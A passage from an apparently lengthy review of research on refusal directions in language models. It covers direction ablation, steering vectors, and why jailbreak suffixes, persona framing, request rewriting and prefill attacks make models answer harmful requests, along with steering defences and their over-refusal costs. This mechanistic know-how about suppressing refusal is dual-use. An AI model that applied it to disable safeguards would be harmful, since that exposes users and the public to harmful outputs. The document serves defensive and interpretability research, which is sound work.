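| Qwen3 14B | 0 | 6 | 6 | 17 | 19 |

For Qwen3 8B, removing one direction was nowhere near enough to suppress refusal, whichever method he used to find it. By contrast, Wang, Miehling and colleagues found that removing one direction was enough for Qwen2.5 3B and Llama-3.1 8B.

The difference probably isn't due to noise. Winninger also removed up to ten random directions, and the refusal rates of Qwen3 8B and 14B didn't change. In Qwen3 1.7B, removing random directions raised attack success from 22% to 45%, so some of the gain from removing five refusal directions in that model may come from general damage to the model.

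Winninger suggests that larger models encode complex behaviours in more dimensions. His Qwen3 results fit this, but size can't be the whole explanation, because Arditi and colleagues had to remove only one direction to stop the older Qwen 72B from refusing. Newer safety training or the ability to reason before answering could matter more. The methods may also have missed the right direction in Qwen3 14B, where even five directions had little effect.

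These estimates depend heavily on the method. In Qwen3 8B, removing five directions found by the refusal-cone search raised attack success to only 34%, compared with 73% for Winninger's own five. Judging the answers was also difficult, and the two language models he used as judges disagreed on 16% of cases.

Most of Winninger's extra directions don't meet the definition of a refusal direction. He added each of his five directions to Qwen3 8B on harmless prompts. The first caused refusal, as expected. The second caused some refusals but soon made the model produce nonsense, and the other three had no meaningful effect. Ablation was also much less effective when he left out the first direction. The extra directions seem to support refusal without being able to trigger it, although Winninger says a mistake in his implementation could also explain the asymmetry.

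Another way to estimate the size of a subspace is to measure how activations vary. *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces* (2026) counts the principal components, or main axes of variation, needed to account for 80% of the variation among refused prompts. The count was substantially higher for wrongly refused harmless prompts than for harmful ones. This may make over-refusal harder to fix by editing a few directions, but it is weak evidence about the number of refusal mechanisms because activations can vary for reasons unrelated to refusal, such as the prompt's topic.

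Counting directions can also overstate the number of mechanisms. Joad and colleagues analysed the directions for their 11 kinds of refusal with sparse autoencoders, networks that break an activation down into a small number of active features. They found a core of features common to all 11 kinds and a longer list specific to particular topics or styles. When they rebuilt the directions from refusal-related features alone, the rebuilt directions typically had cosine similarities of 0.85 to 0.97 with the originals. Directions that look quite different can therefore combine many of the same features.

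### Hundreds of nearly orthogonal directions

*Steering Beyond the Support* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports far more directions that prevent refusal. Without using examples of jailbreaks, the researchers searched for directions that caused large and consistent changes at a later layer when added at an early one, and they penalized directions for being similar to one another. They then added each direction while the model processed harmful requests, and counted how many directions produced a harmful answer to each request. The table shows the average counts, with the share of all directions tried in brackets.

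| Model | Out of 128 | Out of 256 | Out of 512 | Mean cosine similarity among the 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 62 (48%) | 95 (37%) | 148 (29%) | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 (59%) | 126 (49%) | 185 (36%) | 0.09 |
| Mistral v2 7B | 94 (73%) | 154 (60%) | 267 (52%) | 0.06 |

The number of successful directions kept growing as the search widened, although the success rate fell. A defender would probably struggle to list every direction that might stop a model from refusing. Chen and colleagues draw a similar conclusion, and use the directions to train a defence that isn't limited to known jailbreaks.

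The last column compares the directions only with one another and includes the unsuccessful ones, so it does not show that hundreds of directions bypass the refusal vector. Vectors can be nearly orthogonal to one another and still share a component along the refusal direction.

The mean similarity even gives an estimate of how much the directions have in common. Let $m$ be the average of $K$ vectors of length 1, and let $c$ be their mean pairwise cosine similarity. Then

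$$\lVert m \rVert^2 = \frac{1}{K} + \Big(1 - \frac{1}{K}\Big)c$$

For Llama-3 8B, with $K = 512$ and $c = 0.11$, the length of $m$ is 0.33, which is also the average cosine similarity between the 512 directions and $m$. For random directions it would be about 0.04. The calculation assumes that positive and negative similarities can cancel in the reported mean. So the directions share a noticeable common component, even though a typical pair is nearly orthogonal.

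If that common direction pointed away from refusal, a third of a typical vector's strength would go toward reducing the refusal component, and a steering vector would directly oppose that part of the attack. If the common direction were unrelated to refusal, the case for a bypass would be stronger. The similarities among the 512 directions don't show which is true.

Chen and colleagues also injected the directions into the model instead of activating them with prompts. Mishra and colleagues found a gap between steering and text-only attacks, so many of these directions may be impossible to activate with any prompt.

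### Orthogonal vectors for writing code

Behaviors other than refusal can also have many interchangeable directions. In *I found >800 orthogonal "write code" steering vectors*, Jacob G-W (2024) started with a vector that made a small chat model, Qwen1.5 1.8B, answer in code when he added it at layer 8. He then searched for vectors that were orthogonal to it and to each other but produced similar activations at layer 16. More than 800 of them also made the model write code, in a space of only 2,048 dimensions. He also found many orthogonal alternatives to a vector that stopped the model from refusing.

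The model probably doesn't have 800 separate mechanisms for writing code. The new vectors have a length of about 20, compared with 7 for the original, which suggests that they are unusual. When Jacob G-W shortened some of them to 7, the model no longer wrote code. The vectors may be artificial inputs that the model never encounters in normal use, although he points out that they worked on a range of prompts.

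A weak shared component could explain part of the result. For any set of orthogonal vectors, the squared cosine similarities with a fixed direction add up to at most 1. If 800 vectors overlapped equally with one "write code" direction, each could have a cosine similarity of at most $1/\sqrt{800}$, or about 0.035. A vector of length 20 would push the activation by at most 0.7 along that direction. For this explanation to hold, that push would have to be enough to make the model write code, while the push of about 0.25 from a vector of length 7 would have to be too small.

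Another explanation is that the layers between 8 and 16 transform activations non-linearly, so very different changes at layer 8 can lead to nearly the same change at layer 16. The search selected for vectors that were orthogonal at layer 8 but had similar effects at layer 16.

The same could be true of the directions that Chen and colleagues injected at an early layer. Some may be orthogonal to the refusal vector there but suppress the refusal component at the later layer where a defender adds the vector. Others may leave that component intact and prevent refusal another way. Measuring the refusal component at the defender's layer, with and without each injection, would separate the two groups.

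## Can one direction represent every kind of harmful request?

One direction probably can't represent every kind of harmful request, but it can cover a wide range. Directions extracted from different kinds of harmful content tend to be similar, and a direction from one kind often works on others. The evidence comes mostly from plain requests and jailbreaks that use images, so this pattern may not hold for text jailbreaks.

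### The coverage argument

A model may represent different kinds of harmful request differently, such as helping someone commit fraud and writing abuse about a minority. A developer builds a steering vector from a limited sample of harmful prompts, so the vector averages over the kinds in that sample. If a kind is rare or absent, the vector may not represent it well, and an attacker could get past the defence just by making a request of that kind.

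To make this exact, let $\delta_k$ be the average activation on harmful prompts of kind $k$ minus the average on harmless prompts. If kind $k$ makes up a share $p_k$ of the harmful sample, the difference in means is

$$r = \sum_k p_k\,\delta_k$$

A kind that is missing from the sample has $p_k = 0$ and contributes nothing. How much this matters depends on the angles between the differences. Suppose that each $\delta_k$ has length 1, that any two have the same cosine similarity $c$, and that the sample contains $K$ kinds in equal shares. Then the cosine similarity between the vector and a kind in the sample is

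$$\cos(r, \delta_{\text{in}}) = \sqrt{\frac{1 + (K-1)c}{K}}$$

For an absent kind that also has similarity $c$ with each of the others, it is $c$ divided by that square root.

| Similarity between kinds ($c$) | 2 kinds in sample: kind present | 2 kinds in sample: kind absent | 11 kinds in sample: kind present | 11 kinds in sample: kind absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.71 | 0 | 0.30 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.81 | 0.37 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
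| 0.6 | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.94 |

If the directions for two kinds of harmful request have a cosine similarity of 0.6, each has a similarity of 0.89 with their average, so one vector represents both quite well. If the directions for eleven kinds are orthogonal, each has a similarity of only 0.30 with their average, and a twelfth orthogonal direction left out of the average has a similarity of zero. When the directions are similar, leaving one out makes little difference.

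When kinds of harmful request have unequal shares of the sample, the vector represents the rarer kinds less well. If two orthogonal kinds make up 90% and 10% of the sample, the rarer one has a similarity of only 0.11 with the vector. This rises to 0.66 if the two kinds have a similarity of 0.6 with each other.

So a single vector represents every kind of harm well only if the differences are nearly parallel.

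### How similar are the measured directions?

Joad and colleagues measured these angles in Gemma-2 9B. Only six of their 11 categories concern safety or content policy: two general sets of unsafe requests, hate speech, help with crimes, potentially inappropriate topics, and professional advice the model isn't qualified to give. Four cover requests that are incomplete, impossible to answer definitively, beyond the model's abilities, or addressed to it as if it were human. The last comes from XSTest, a test set that mixes unsafe requests with harmless ones that look similar.

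The directions for the six content categories have an average pairwise cosine similarity of 0.77, ranging from 0.51 to 0.92, with hate speech and crime the closest pair. Each direction has a similarity of 0.79 to 0.95 with the average of the six, so that average covers them fairly well. Across all 11 categories, the average pairwise similarity falls to 0.55, and similarities with the overall average range from 0.57 to 0.96.

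Sampling noise doesn't explain the differences between categories. When Joad and colleagues re-estimated directions from new samples of 32 prompts of each type, directions for the same category had an average similarity of at least 0.95. Subject matter doesn't seem to explain them either, because each category covered many subjects and the same subjects appeared in several categories.

However, some of the similarity may come from the method, because ten of the 11 directions use the same pool of harmless prompts. If the average activations for hate speech, crime and harmless prompts were mutually orthogonal and equal in length, subtracting the harmless average from the other two would still give differences with a cosine similarity of 0.5. Similarities of 0.4 to 0.6 are therefore weak evidence of a shared refusal signal.

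The XSTest direction is a partial check because it uses different harmless prompts. Its cosine similarity is 0.39 to 0.72 with the six content directions, but only -0.06 to 0.24 with the four directions for incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing requests. The content categories therefore seem to have much in common, while the other four may share less with them than the full set of cosines suggests.

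### Different representations can feed one control

A vector built from one kind of harmful request may still work on another, even if the directions for the two kinds have low cosine similarity. The defender adds the vector to the model's activations on every prompt, so it doesn't have to detect harmful requests, only push the activations far enough along whatever direction makes the model refuse.

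Suppose activations have three coordinates. The model refuses whenever the first, $g$, exceeds 2. The second indicates whether the request concerns fraud, and the third whether it concerns hate speech. Activations for fraud requests differ from those for harmless prompts by $(3, 4, 0)$, and activations for hate speech requests differ by $(3, 0, 4)$, so the two differences have a cosine similarity of only 0.36.

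A developer who builds a vector from fraud prompts alone gets the direction $(0.6,\ 0.8,\ 0)$. A dose of 5 adds 3 to $g$ on any prompt. If a jailbreak has lowered $g$ to 0 on a hate speech request, steering raises it to 3 and the model refuses, even though the developer never used a hate speech prompt to build the vector.

Now suppose the model has separate controls and refuses hate speech only when the third coordinate exceeds 2. The fraud vector adds nothing to that coordinate, so a jailbreak that lowers the coordinate to 0 succeeds at any dose. The cosine similarity between the two kinds of request is still 0.36, so an experimenter can't use it to distinguish a shared control from separate ones and has to intervene on the model and observe its behavior.

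*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) offers some independent support for distinguishing how a model represents harm from what controls its refusals. It reports that steering along a harmfulness direction doesn't always cause refusal, and that steering along a refusal direction generally causes more refusal.

Even if one direction controls refusal for every kind of harmful request, the defender must apply a steering vector twice as strongly to get the same effect on refusal if its cosine similarity with that direction is 0.3 instead of 0.6. Most of the added vector lies in other directions, where it could damage answers to harmless requests.

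### Steering with each of the 11 directions

Joad and colleagues steered with each of the 11 directions separately and tested each one on the same 200 prompts, half of which the model should refuse. They conclude that all the directions produce nearly the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal. For Gemma-2 9B, the table gives the range of results, in per cent, across the directions in each group.

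| Dose | Content directions (6): refusal | Content directions (6): over-refusal | Incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing (4): refusal | Incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported and humanizing (4): over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 93–97 | 21–29 | 89–95 | 20–24 |
| 30 | 97–99 | 56–82 | 91–96 | 38–40 |
| 60 | 99–100 | 96–100 | 94–100 | 47–71 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 | 98–100 | 88–97 |

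The results are nearly identical only at the highest dose, where the model refuses almost everything. Any vector strong enough to make a model refuse every prompt would produce the same figures, so this agreement is weak evidence of a shared control. At a dose of 30, the content directions cause considerably more over-refusal than the other four.

These figures are more useful for comparing directions than for measuring how much steering helped. The paper reports both rates as 50% without steering, but it's hard to see why steering weakly toward refusal would reduce over-refusal from 50% to 20–29%.

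Even a direction built from incomplete requests can make Gemma refuse harmful ones. Steering with random sparse-autoencoder features had much weaker effects, so pushing activations in an arbitrary direction isn't enough. But the result only partly carried over to the other two models. At the doses chosen for the main comparison, the incomplete-request direction produced refusal rates of 65% in Llama-3 8B and 50% in Qwen 7B, while every other direction produced at least 88%.

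The directions for XSTest and incomplete requests both cause refusal in Gemma, even though they are almost orthogonal (cosine similarity -0.06). They may still not be two separate controls, because each has a similarity of 0.55 with one of the general safety directions. As with a refusal cone, this overlap could explain both effects.

The directions differed more clearly in the reasons the model gave for refusing. Gemma always cited its own limitations when steered along the humanizing direction, even on harmful requests, and always cited safety or ethics when steered along the direction for inappropriate topics. The effect was less consistent in Llama-3 8B, where safety was the most common reason under the humanizing direction, at 48% of responses.

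### How much do the internal features overlap?

Joad and colleagues attribute the shared effect to sparse-autoencoder features that the categories have in common. For each category, they ranked 16,384 features by how much more often each was active on refused prompts than on harmless prompts that the model answered. At layer 20 of Gemma-2 9B, any two categories shared between 767 and 977 of their top 1,000 features.

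This probably overstates the size of the common core. The paper also reports that about 890 features at that layer appear in all 11 lists, which is impossible if some pairs of lists share only 767. A list of 1,000 features is also very long. *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (Khindkar and Povarova, 2026), which used autoencoders from the same collection, reports that only about 91 features are active on a typical token. Many of the 1,000 may barely distinguish refused prompts from answered ones.

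A shared feature can also respond to different things in different categories. For example, a language model labelled one feature as "malware and doxxing requests" when given examples about crime, and as requests to translate or transcribe attached media when given examples of unsupported requests.

The steering experiment is more convincing because it used only the top 10 of these features for each category. In Gemma-2 9B, steering with them raised the refusal rate to at least 89% for 10 of the 11 categories and to 71% for the other category, unsupported requests. So a small set of features from almost any category is enough to cause refusal, although over-refusal also rose.

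### Ablation results are harder to interpret

If every kind of refusal depended on a single direction, ablating a good estimate of it should stop all refusals. Joad and colleagues ablated the safety direction and nearly eliminated refusals for harmful content, but Gemma-2 9B still refused 11% and 15% of prompts in the two general safety sets, and Llama-3 8B still refused 43% in one of them.

They also ablated directions built from other sets of prompts and measured the percentage of refusals that turned into answers on a test set covering all 11 categories. The table shows these percentages, with the second and third rows averaged over five random samples.

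| Prompts used to build the direction | Gemma-2 9B | Llama-3 8B | Qwen 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category at a time (range) | 0–14 | 14–40 | 1–92 |
| Equal numbers from all 11 categories | 46 | 38 | 35 |
| All 11 categories, selected for clear refusals | 79 | 66 | 51 |
| A selected set from one safety dataset | 76 | 61 | 87 |

Lack of coverage can't explain why the single-category directions failed in Gemma, even though the first two rows seem to support the coverage argument. No single category produced a direction that worked broadly, while a mixture of all 11 did much better. But the directions for professional advice and for one of the general safety sets stopped no content-policy refusals, although the test included prompts from their own categories.

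The last row is also hard to reconcile with the coverage argument. A direction from one safety dataset, WildGuardMix, beat the equal mixture in every model, but another direction from the same dataset stopped only 2% of refusals in Gemma. The choice of prompts therefore mattered more than including all 11 categories. But WildGuardMix covers several kinds of harm, so this doesn't test how well a direction from one narrow kind would work.

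Joad and colleagues report in their main results that an equal mixture stops 70% to 87% of refusals, and they take this as evidence of a shared core. Their appendix lists those figures under the selected sets instead. The figures still support a shared core, since one direction from a selected set has a broad effect, but they don't show that sampling more categories produces a better vector.

Even the best directions stopped refusals of harmful content much more often than other refusals. In Gemma, the WildGuardMix direction stopped 96% of refusals in the content categories and XSTest, but only 25% of refusals of incomplete, unanswerable, unsupported or humanizing requests.

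### Evidence for separate controls

Khindkar and Povarova make the most direct case for separate controls. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to reveal the model's own instructions, also in Gemma-2 9B. The directions for the two kinds of refusal had a cosine similarity of 0.25.

At baseline, the model refused or deflected every prompt of both types. Switching off 250 features aligned with the harmful-content direction reduced the rate of refusal or deflection to 55% for harmful prompts but left it at 100% for prompts about the model's instructions. Switching off 250 features aligned with the other direction reduced the rate to 35% for prompts about the model's instructions, but only to 95% for harmful prompts.

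This pattern could come from two separate mechanisms, or from two detectors that feed a shared refusal mechanism later in the model. To test this, Khindkar and Povarova repeated the ablation at layers 9, 20 and 31 and had a language model score each answer from 0 to 5 for compliance. Ablating the harmful-content features barely changed compliance with harmful prompts at layer 9, but raised it by 0.85 points at layer 20 and 0.75 at layer 31. Ablating the other features had a smaller effect on prompts about the model's instructions, and that effect changed less between layers. Khindkar and Povarova conclude that separate mechanisms are more likely.

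The layer results aren't strong evidence for that conclusion, because two detectors could become active at different layers and still feed the same mechanism. At layer 31, switching off the harmful-content features also raised compliance by 0.65 points on prompts about the model's instructions, which we would expect if there were a shared late stage. Khindkar and Povarova instead attribute this to late layers producing the wording of refusals. Each comparison used only 10 to 20 prompts, so the smaller effects could be due to chance.

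They also added the harmful-content direction to prompts about the model's instructions. The model still refused more than 80% of the time, but words associated with harmful content became about four times as frequent in its answers. The model already refused these prompts, so the experiment shows that the direction affects how refusals are worded, but it doesn't test whether the direction could restore a refusal that a jailbreak had suppressed.

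### Transfer to unseen kinds of harm

The closest test of the coverage argument comes from vision-language models. Adding an image to a harmful prompt can make the model answer a request that it would refuse as text alone. Wei, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Defending VLM Jailbreaks via Jailbreak-Related Representation Shift*, tried to reverse this effect. They averaged the activations for harmful prompts that the model answered, subtracted the average for harmful prompts that it refused, and treated the result as a jailbreak direction. Their defence measures how far the image moved the activation along this direction and removes that movement if it is a large enough part of the total shift.

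The cross-category test used a separate direction for each of five kinds of harm in LLaVA-1.5 7B, each built from 50 answered and 50 refused prompts. Each direction was then tested only on the other four kinds. The table gives attack success rates in per cent.

| Kind of harm tested | No defence | Direction from another kind (range over four) | Direction from the mixed dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
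| Harm to animals | 76.7 | 3.8–6.4 | 4.0 |
| Financial harm | 90.7 | 19.8–25.4 | 23.3 |
| Privacy violations | 85.3 | 10.9–13.8 | 11.3 |
| Self-harm | 80.0 | 7.6–10.6 | 8.7 |
| Violence | 92.0 | 13.0–15.2 | 14.0 |

Every direction greatly reduced attack success on all the kinds of harm that weren't used to build it. Directions built from a single, unrelated kind of harm did almost as well as the one built from the mixed dataset, and sometimes slightly better. Financial harm was the hardest to defend against with every direction, including the mixed one, so its higher failure rate doesn't seem to come from a lack of financial examples in the data used to build the direction.

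Wei and colleagues also built directions from two other datasets. Removing each of these reduced attack success on the original dataset from 84.9% to 13.2% and 13.6%, compared with 12.4% for the direction built from the original dataset. Removing a random direction left attack success at 84.2%.

A defender can't assume that an ordinary refusal steering vector would transfer equally well, because Wei and colleagues removed a shift caused by an image, whereas a steering vector adds a fixed amount to every prompt. Their method doesn't cover text-only jailbreaks. The test included new kinds of harm but no new kind of attack, since every jailbreak in the comparison worked by adding an image.

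Their choice of contrast may also help the direction transfer. Both sets of prompts were harmful, so the subtraction should cancel much of the model's representation of the harm and leave mainly the difference between refusing and answering. The usual difference in means keeps that information. Joad and colleagues compared the directions from these two types of contrast in Gemma and found a cosine similarity of only about 0.5. A direction based only on harmless prompts, some wrongly refused and some answered, had a similarity of about 0.1 with the usual one. The usual vector therefore probably includes much besides a general refusal signal, although the low similarity could also arise because wrongful refusals work differently inside the model.

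*The Geometry of Harmfulness in LLMs through Subconcept Probing* (2025) adds some evidence from text. It describes training a simple classifier for each of many subcategories of harm. A small number of directions accounted for most of the variation among the classifiers, and steering along the dominant one nearly eliminated harmful responses on a jailbreak dataset, with a minor loss of usefulness. The researchers derived that direction from all the subcategories, so the experiment doesn't show how it would perform on one they had left out.

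A more direct test would be to build an ordinary steering vector from a sample of harmful requests that omits one kind of harm, add it at a fixed strength, and run the same text jailbreaks on that kind and on the others. If the jailbreaks succeeded more often on the omitted kind, and including it in the sample removed the difference, the defence would be weakened by gaps in the range of harms sampled.

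## Which internal signals do successful jailbreaks change?

Many successful jailbreaks weaken the signal that a refusal steering vector strengthens. Others mainly weaken the signal for harmfulness. One common attack targets the answer and leaves the prompt's activations unchanged. Most of this evidence is correlational, so it shows what changed during a jailbreak but not always which change made the model answer.

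### Suffixes that suppress the refusal direction

Some jailbreaks append a suffix to a harmful request, usually a gibberish string found by an automated search. Arditi and colleagues studied what one such suffix did inside Qwen 1.8B Chat. They took 128 harmful requests that the model refused and ran each one alone, with the suffix, and with a random suffix of the same length. They measured the cosine similarity between the last token's activation and the refusal direction.

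The similarity was high for the plain requests and stayed high with random suffixes. With the adversarial suffix, it fell to about the level seen for harmless instructions.

Arditi and colleagues also looked at attention heads, the units in each layer that bring in information from earlier tokens. The eight heads that normally added most to the refusal direction added much less when the suffix was present, and their attention shifted from the harmful request to the suffix. The refusal component itself therefore probably fell, because these heads were drawing less on the harmful text. The fall in cosine similarity alone doesn't show this, since it could also happen if the rest of the activation grew.

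A steering vector directly opposes this kind of attack. However, if the suffix lowers the refusal component to the level of a harmless prompt, steering strongly enough to restore refusal would push harmless prompts just as far toward refusal. The analysis covers only one suffix on one small model, and Arditi and colleagues don't claim that it fully explains how suffixes work.

### One vector against many jailbreaks

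In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024) looked for a mechanism shared by different jailbreaks. They tested 25 jailbreak types with 352 harmful prompts on Vicuna 7B and 13B, Qwen1.5 14B and MPT 7B. For each of the more effective types, they computed a jailbreak vector, which is the average activation for requests with the jailbreak minus the average for the same requests without it.

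Most pairs of these vectors had cosine similarities of 0.4 to 0.6. To test whether a vector from one jailbreak type could stop the others, Ball and colleagues collected 20 successful examples of each type that they hadn't used to build its vector. They then subtracted each vector from the model's activations while it processed the examples. The attack success rate was 100% before subtraction, and the table gives the average rate afterwards, in per cent.

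| Model | Jailbreak vectors (range) | Random vector of the same length |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13 | 66 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14 | 57 |
| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4 | 61 |
| MPT 7B | 0–11 | 71 |

The vector built from gibberish suffixes stopped every attack in the three models where the researchers tested it, including jailbreaks written in ordinary language. Adding the vectors to plain harmful requests instead led the models to give harmful answers to 27% to 93% of the requests, depending on the model and vector, compared with 0% to 19% for a random vector.

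Ball and colleagues conclude that the jailbreaks share a common component, but the cosine similarities are weak evidence for this. Every vector is computed by subtracting the same average, the one for plain harmful requests. A shared baseline alone could produce similarities of about 0.5, as with the directions for different kinds of refusal.

The subtraction test has a related problem. Subtracting a jailbreak vector adds the average activation for plain harmful requests, which the models normally refuse. Subtracting any of these vectors therefore pushes the model toward refusal, which could stop many jailbreaks even if they worked in different ways.

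This is still good news for defenders, because steering with a fixed vector restored refusal against jailbreak types that weren't used to build it. But the test used only successful jailbreaks, so it doesn't show how often the same steering would make the models refuse harmless requests.

### Signals that predict success often don't transfer

Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and tested the results on five models with three to eight billion parameters. They trained probes (small classifiers) to predict whether an attack would succeed, using the activation at the last prompt token.

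When the training and test sets included the same attack methods, the probes were more than 80% accurate for two Llama models and Ministral 8B, and at least 70% accurate for Gemma 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. Half of the examples were successful attacks, so guessing would be 50% accurate.

Kirch and colleagues then trained probes on nine of the ten most successful methods at a time, holding out a different one each time. Accuracy on the held-out attack was often below 50%, mean accuracy was typically under 70%, and few probes exceeded 80%. Non-linear probes also did poorly on held-out attacks. Accuracy was consistently higher only for Ministral, which they describe as having had no explicit safety training, so some attacks may have failed on it for reasons other than refusal.

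Kirch and colleagues infer that different jailbreaks use different features of the prompt, though they acknowledge that universal features may exist that their probes couldn't detect. Another possible explanation is that the probes partly learned to recognize the attack method. If one method usually succeeds and another usually fails, identifying the method predicts success well, but it doesn't help with a method the probe has never seen. If a new method resembles a known one in a misleading way, accuracy could even fall below chance.

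Their results are compatible with those of Ball and colleagues, because different jailbreaks could change different signals early in the model but all reduce the same refusal signal later. A probe trained on some of the early changes would then fail on others, while steering along the refusal direction would work against all of the jailbreaks.

Kirch and colleagues reduced harmful answers by pushing the model's activations in the direction that their probes associated with failed jailbreaks. Non-linear probes worked best. But they tested this on 100 plain harmful requests, so it doesn't show that the push would stop an unfamiliar jailbreak.

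### Harmfulness and refusal are different signals

A jailbreak could cause the model to represent a harmful request as harmless, or it could stop the model from refusing a request it still represents as harmful. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues tried to distinguish these two effects in Llama-2 7B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2 7B.

The researchers compared activations at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the chat template that follows it, just before the answer begins. Refusal depends heavily on the template tokens. When the researchers removed them, refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 85% in Llama-2, from 96% to 59% in Llama-3 and from 98% to 81% in Qwen2.

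At the end of the request, activations for harmful prompts that the model answered mostly resembled those for other harmful prompts, and activations for harmless prompts that it refused mostly resembled those for other harmless prompts. At the end of the template, activations in the later layers instead grouped by whether the model would refuse. Activations therefore mainly reflect harmfulness at the end of the request and refusal at the end of the template.

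To test this causally, the researchers asked the model whether a harmless request could cause harm. Without steering, the model should answer no. Adding the harmfulness direction tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it at no. If the refusal direction also made the model treat the request as more harmful, it should have changed the answer to yes.

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness direction to study three kinds of jailbreak: optimized suffixes, persuasive rewriting and prompt templates. They report that certain jailbreaks reduce the refusal signal without suppressing the harmfulness signal. They also found that harmfulness directions vary more across risk categories than refusal directions do, which is consistent with different representations of harm acting through a shared refusal mechanism.

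This helps explain an apparent disagreement in earlier work. Ball and colleagues found that successful jailbreaks reduced the similarity between the model's activations and a "harmfulness" direction. But they extracted that direction from the marker at the end of the instruction, where the activation may mostly reflect refusal. When they averaged over all the instruction's tokens, the reduction was smaller in every model except MPT 7B.

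The size of the reduction also didn't track how well a jailbreak worked. The two jailbreaks that tended to reduce the similarity the most had success rates of 79% and 33% on Vicuna 13B. On Qwen1.5 14B, another jailbreak succeeded 97% of the time with a smaller reduction. If the direction does mostly reflect refusal, this jailbreak may have worked partly through some other signal. Or it may have needed only a small reduction to get below the model's threshold for refusing.

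### Three attacks with three different patterns

In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) measured both signals for three kinds of jailbreak on Llama-3.1 8B. They derived the two directions from 300 harmful and 300 harmless prompts, using the same two token positions as Zhao and colleagues. The directions were most similar around layer 12 and nearly orthogonal at layer 27. The table shows what successful jailbreaks did to the two signals at layer 27, before and during the model's answer.

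| Type of attack | Harmfulness signal in the prompt | Refusal signal in the prompt | Both signals during the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona framing | Active | Suppressed | Strong |
| Rewriting the request | Pushed below zero | Active | Strong |
| Disguising the request as code | Suppressed | Suppressed | Moderate |

A steering vector directly opposes the change that persona framing makes. The rewriting attack is more worrying because the model answered even though the refusal signal was active. This attack is the closest of the three to an orthogonal bypass, since the signal that fell was nearly orthogonal to the refusal direction. The result also conflicts with the paper's general claim that successful attacks suppress the refusal direction while the model processes the prompt.

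Adding the refusal direction to ordinary harmless prompts makes the model refuse, even though their harmfulness signal is low. This suggests that the model doesn't need both signals to refuse. A weak harmfulness signal is therefore unlikely to block a steering vector by itself, unless pushing it below zero has some further effect.

Alternatively, the refusal signal may have been active but too weak to cause refusal, in which case a steering vector might work well. Or the rewriting may have made the requests milder. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations, because Chua and colleagues measured the signals but didn't restore them one at a time to see which would bring refusal back.

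The choice of layer also matters. Layer 27 is in the last fifth of the model, a range that Arditi and colleagues excluded from their search. Chua and colleagues report that the patterns hold across all the layers where the two directions are separate, and that Qwen2.5 7B behaves similarly. But the model may already have determined its response by layer 27, and a defender would usually add a steering vector earlier.

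Under the first two attacks, both signals returned strongly while the model was answering, but it continued to answer. A strong refusal signal therefore doesn't guarantee that the model will refuse once it has started answering. Chua and colleagues use this finding to motivate a training method that links the two signals in both the prompt and the answer.

### Attacks on the answer instead of the prompt

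In a prefill attack, the attacker writes the first few words of the model's answer so that the model appears to have already agreed. This requires an interface that lets users write part of the answer, which an ordinary chat window doesn't allow.

The attack can't change the prompt's activations, because the model computes them before it processes the prefilled words. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) tested the attack on four small models. Refusal of harmful requests fell from 100% to 3% in Qwen2.5 1.5B, from 98% to 5% in Qwen2.5 3B, from 63% to 0% in SmolLM2 1.7B, and from 100% to 0% in Phi-3-mini. The attack was less effective on two larger models, leaving refusal at 24% in Qwen2.5 7B and 15% in Phi-3-medium 14B.

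In Qwen2.5 1.5B, a probe's average harmfulness score was 0.975 for harmful requests that the model answered and 0.055 for harmless requests. So a strong harm signal in the prompt isn't always enough to make the model refuse, even when no attack has weakened that signal.

#### No good single direction for predicting refusal

Kwon looked for a direction that separated refusal from compliance under the attack. The full attack left too few refusals to study, so Kwon used a weaker version on 70 harmful prompts. Qwen2.5 1.5B refused 41 of them and answered 29.

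Kwon scored each direction by its AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen refused prompt scores higher than an answered one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. The initial direction, the average activation for refused prompts minus the average for answered ones, scored 0.648. The best single direction from any layer and any of the first four positions in the generated answer scored 0.727, which is probably an overestimate because it's the highest of many scores. A linear probe that could combine information across the whole activation scored about 0.85.

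Steering with the initial direction restored no refusals under the full attack at any strength tested. Kwon concludes that the decision to refuse depends on many directions. But the initial direction was computed from only 70 prompts, so it could also be a poor estimate of a better single direction. The finding also doesn't hold for every model, since a single direction did about as well as the full probe in SmolLM2.

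#### Other vectors did restore refusal

Different vectors worked much better on the same model. The table shows refusal rates under the full attack, in per cent.

| What Kwon added, and where | Harmful requests refused | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Direction from the 41 refused and 29 answered prompts | 0 | Not reported |
| Harm direction, in the answer only | 48 | 12 |
| Harm direction, in the prompt and the answer | 58 | 40 |
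| Average shift from an attacked answer to a refusal, early in the answer | 74 | 18 |

A random vector restored refusal of 14% of harmful requests in the second row's setting and none in the last row's. The result in the last row also held on prompts that Kwon hadn't used to compute the shift, and a similar test on Phi-3-mini restored refusal of 69% of harmful requests.

The last intervention uses the average difference between two sets of activations. This is one fixed vector, even if it combines many features, although Kwon presents the intervention as restoring a multidimensional state rather than a single direction. The experiment therefore suggests that a fixed vector can restore refusal against a prefill attack if the developer builds it from the right examples. This vector came from the attack itself, so the result provides little evidence about attacks the developer hasn't seen.

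The third row is closest to ordinary refusal steering, because the harm direction came from harmful and harmless prompts and Kwon added it throughout the text. Adding the direction stopped more than half of the attacks but also made the model refuse many harmless requests.

#### Why the model keeps answering

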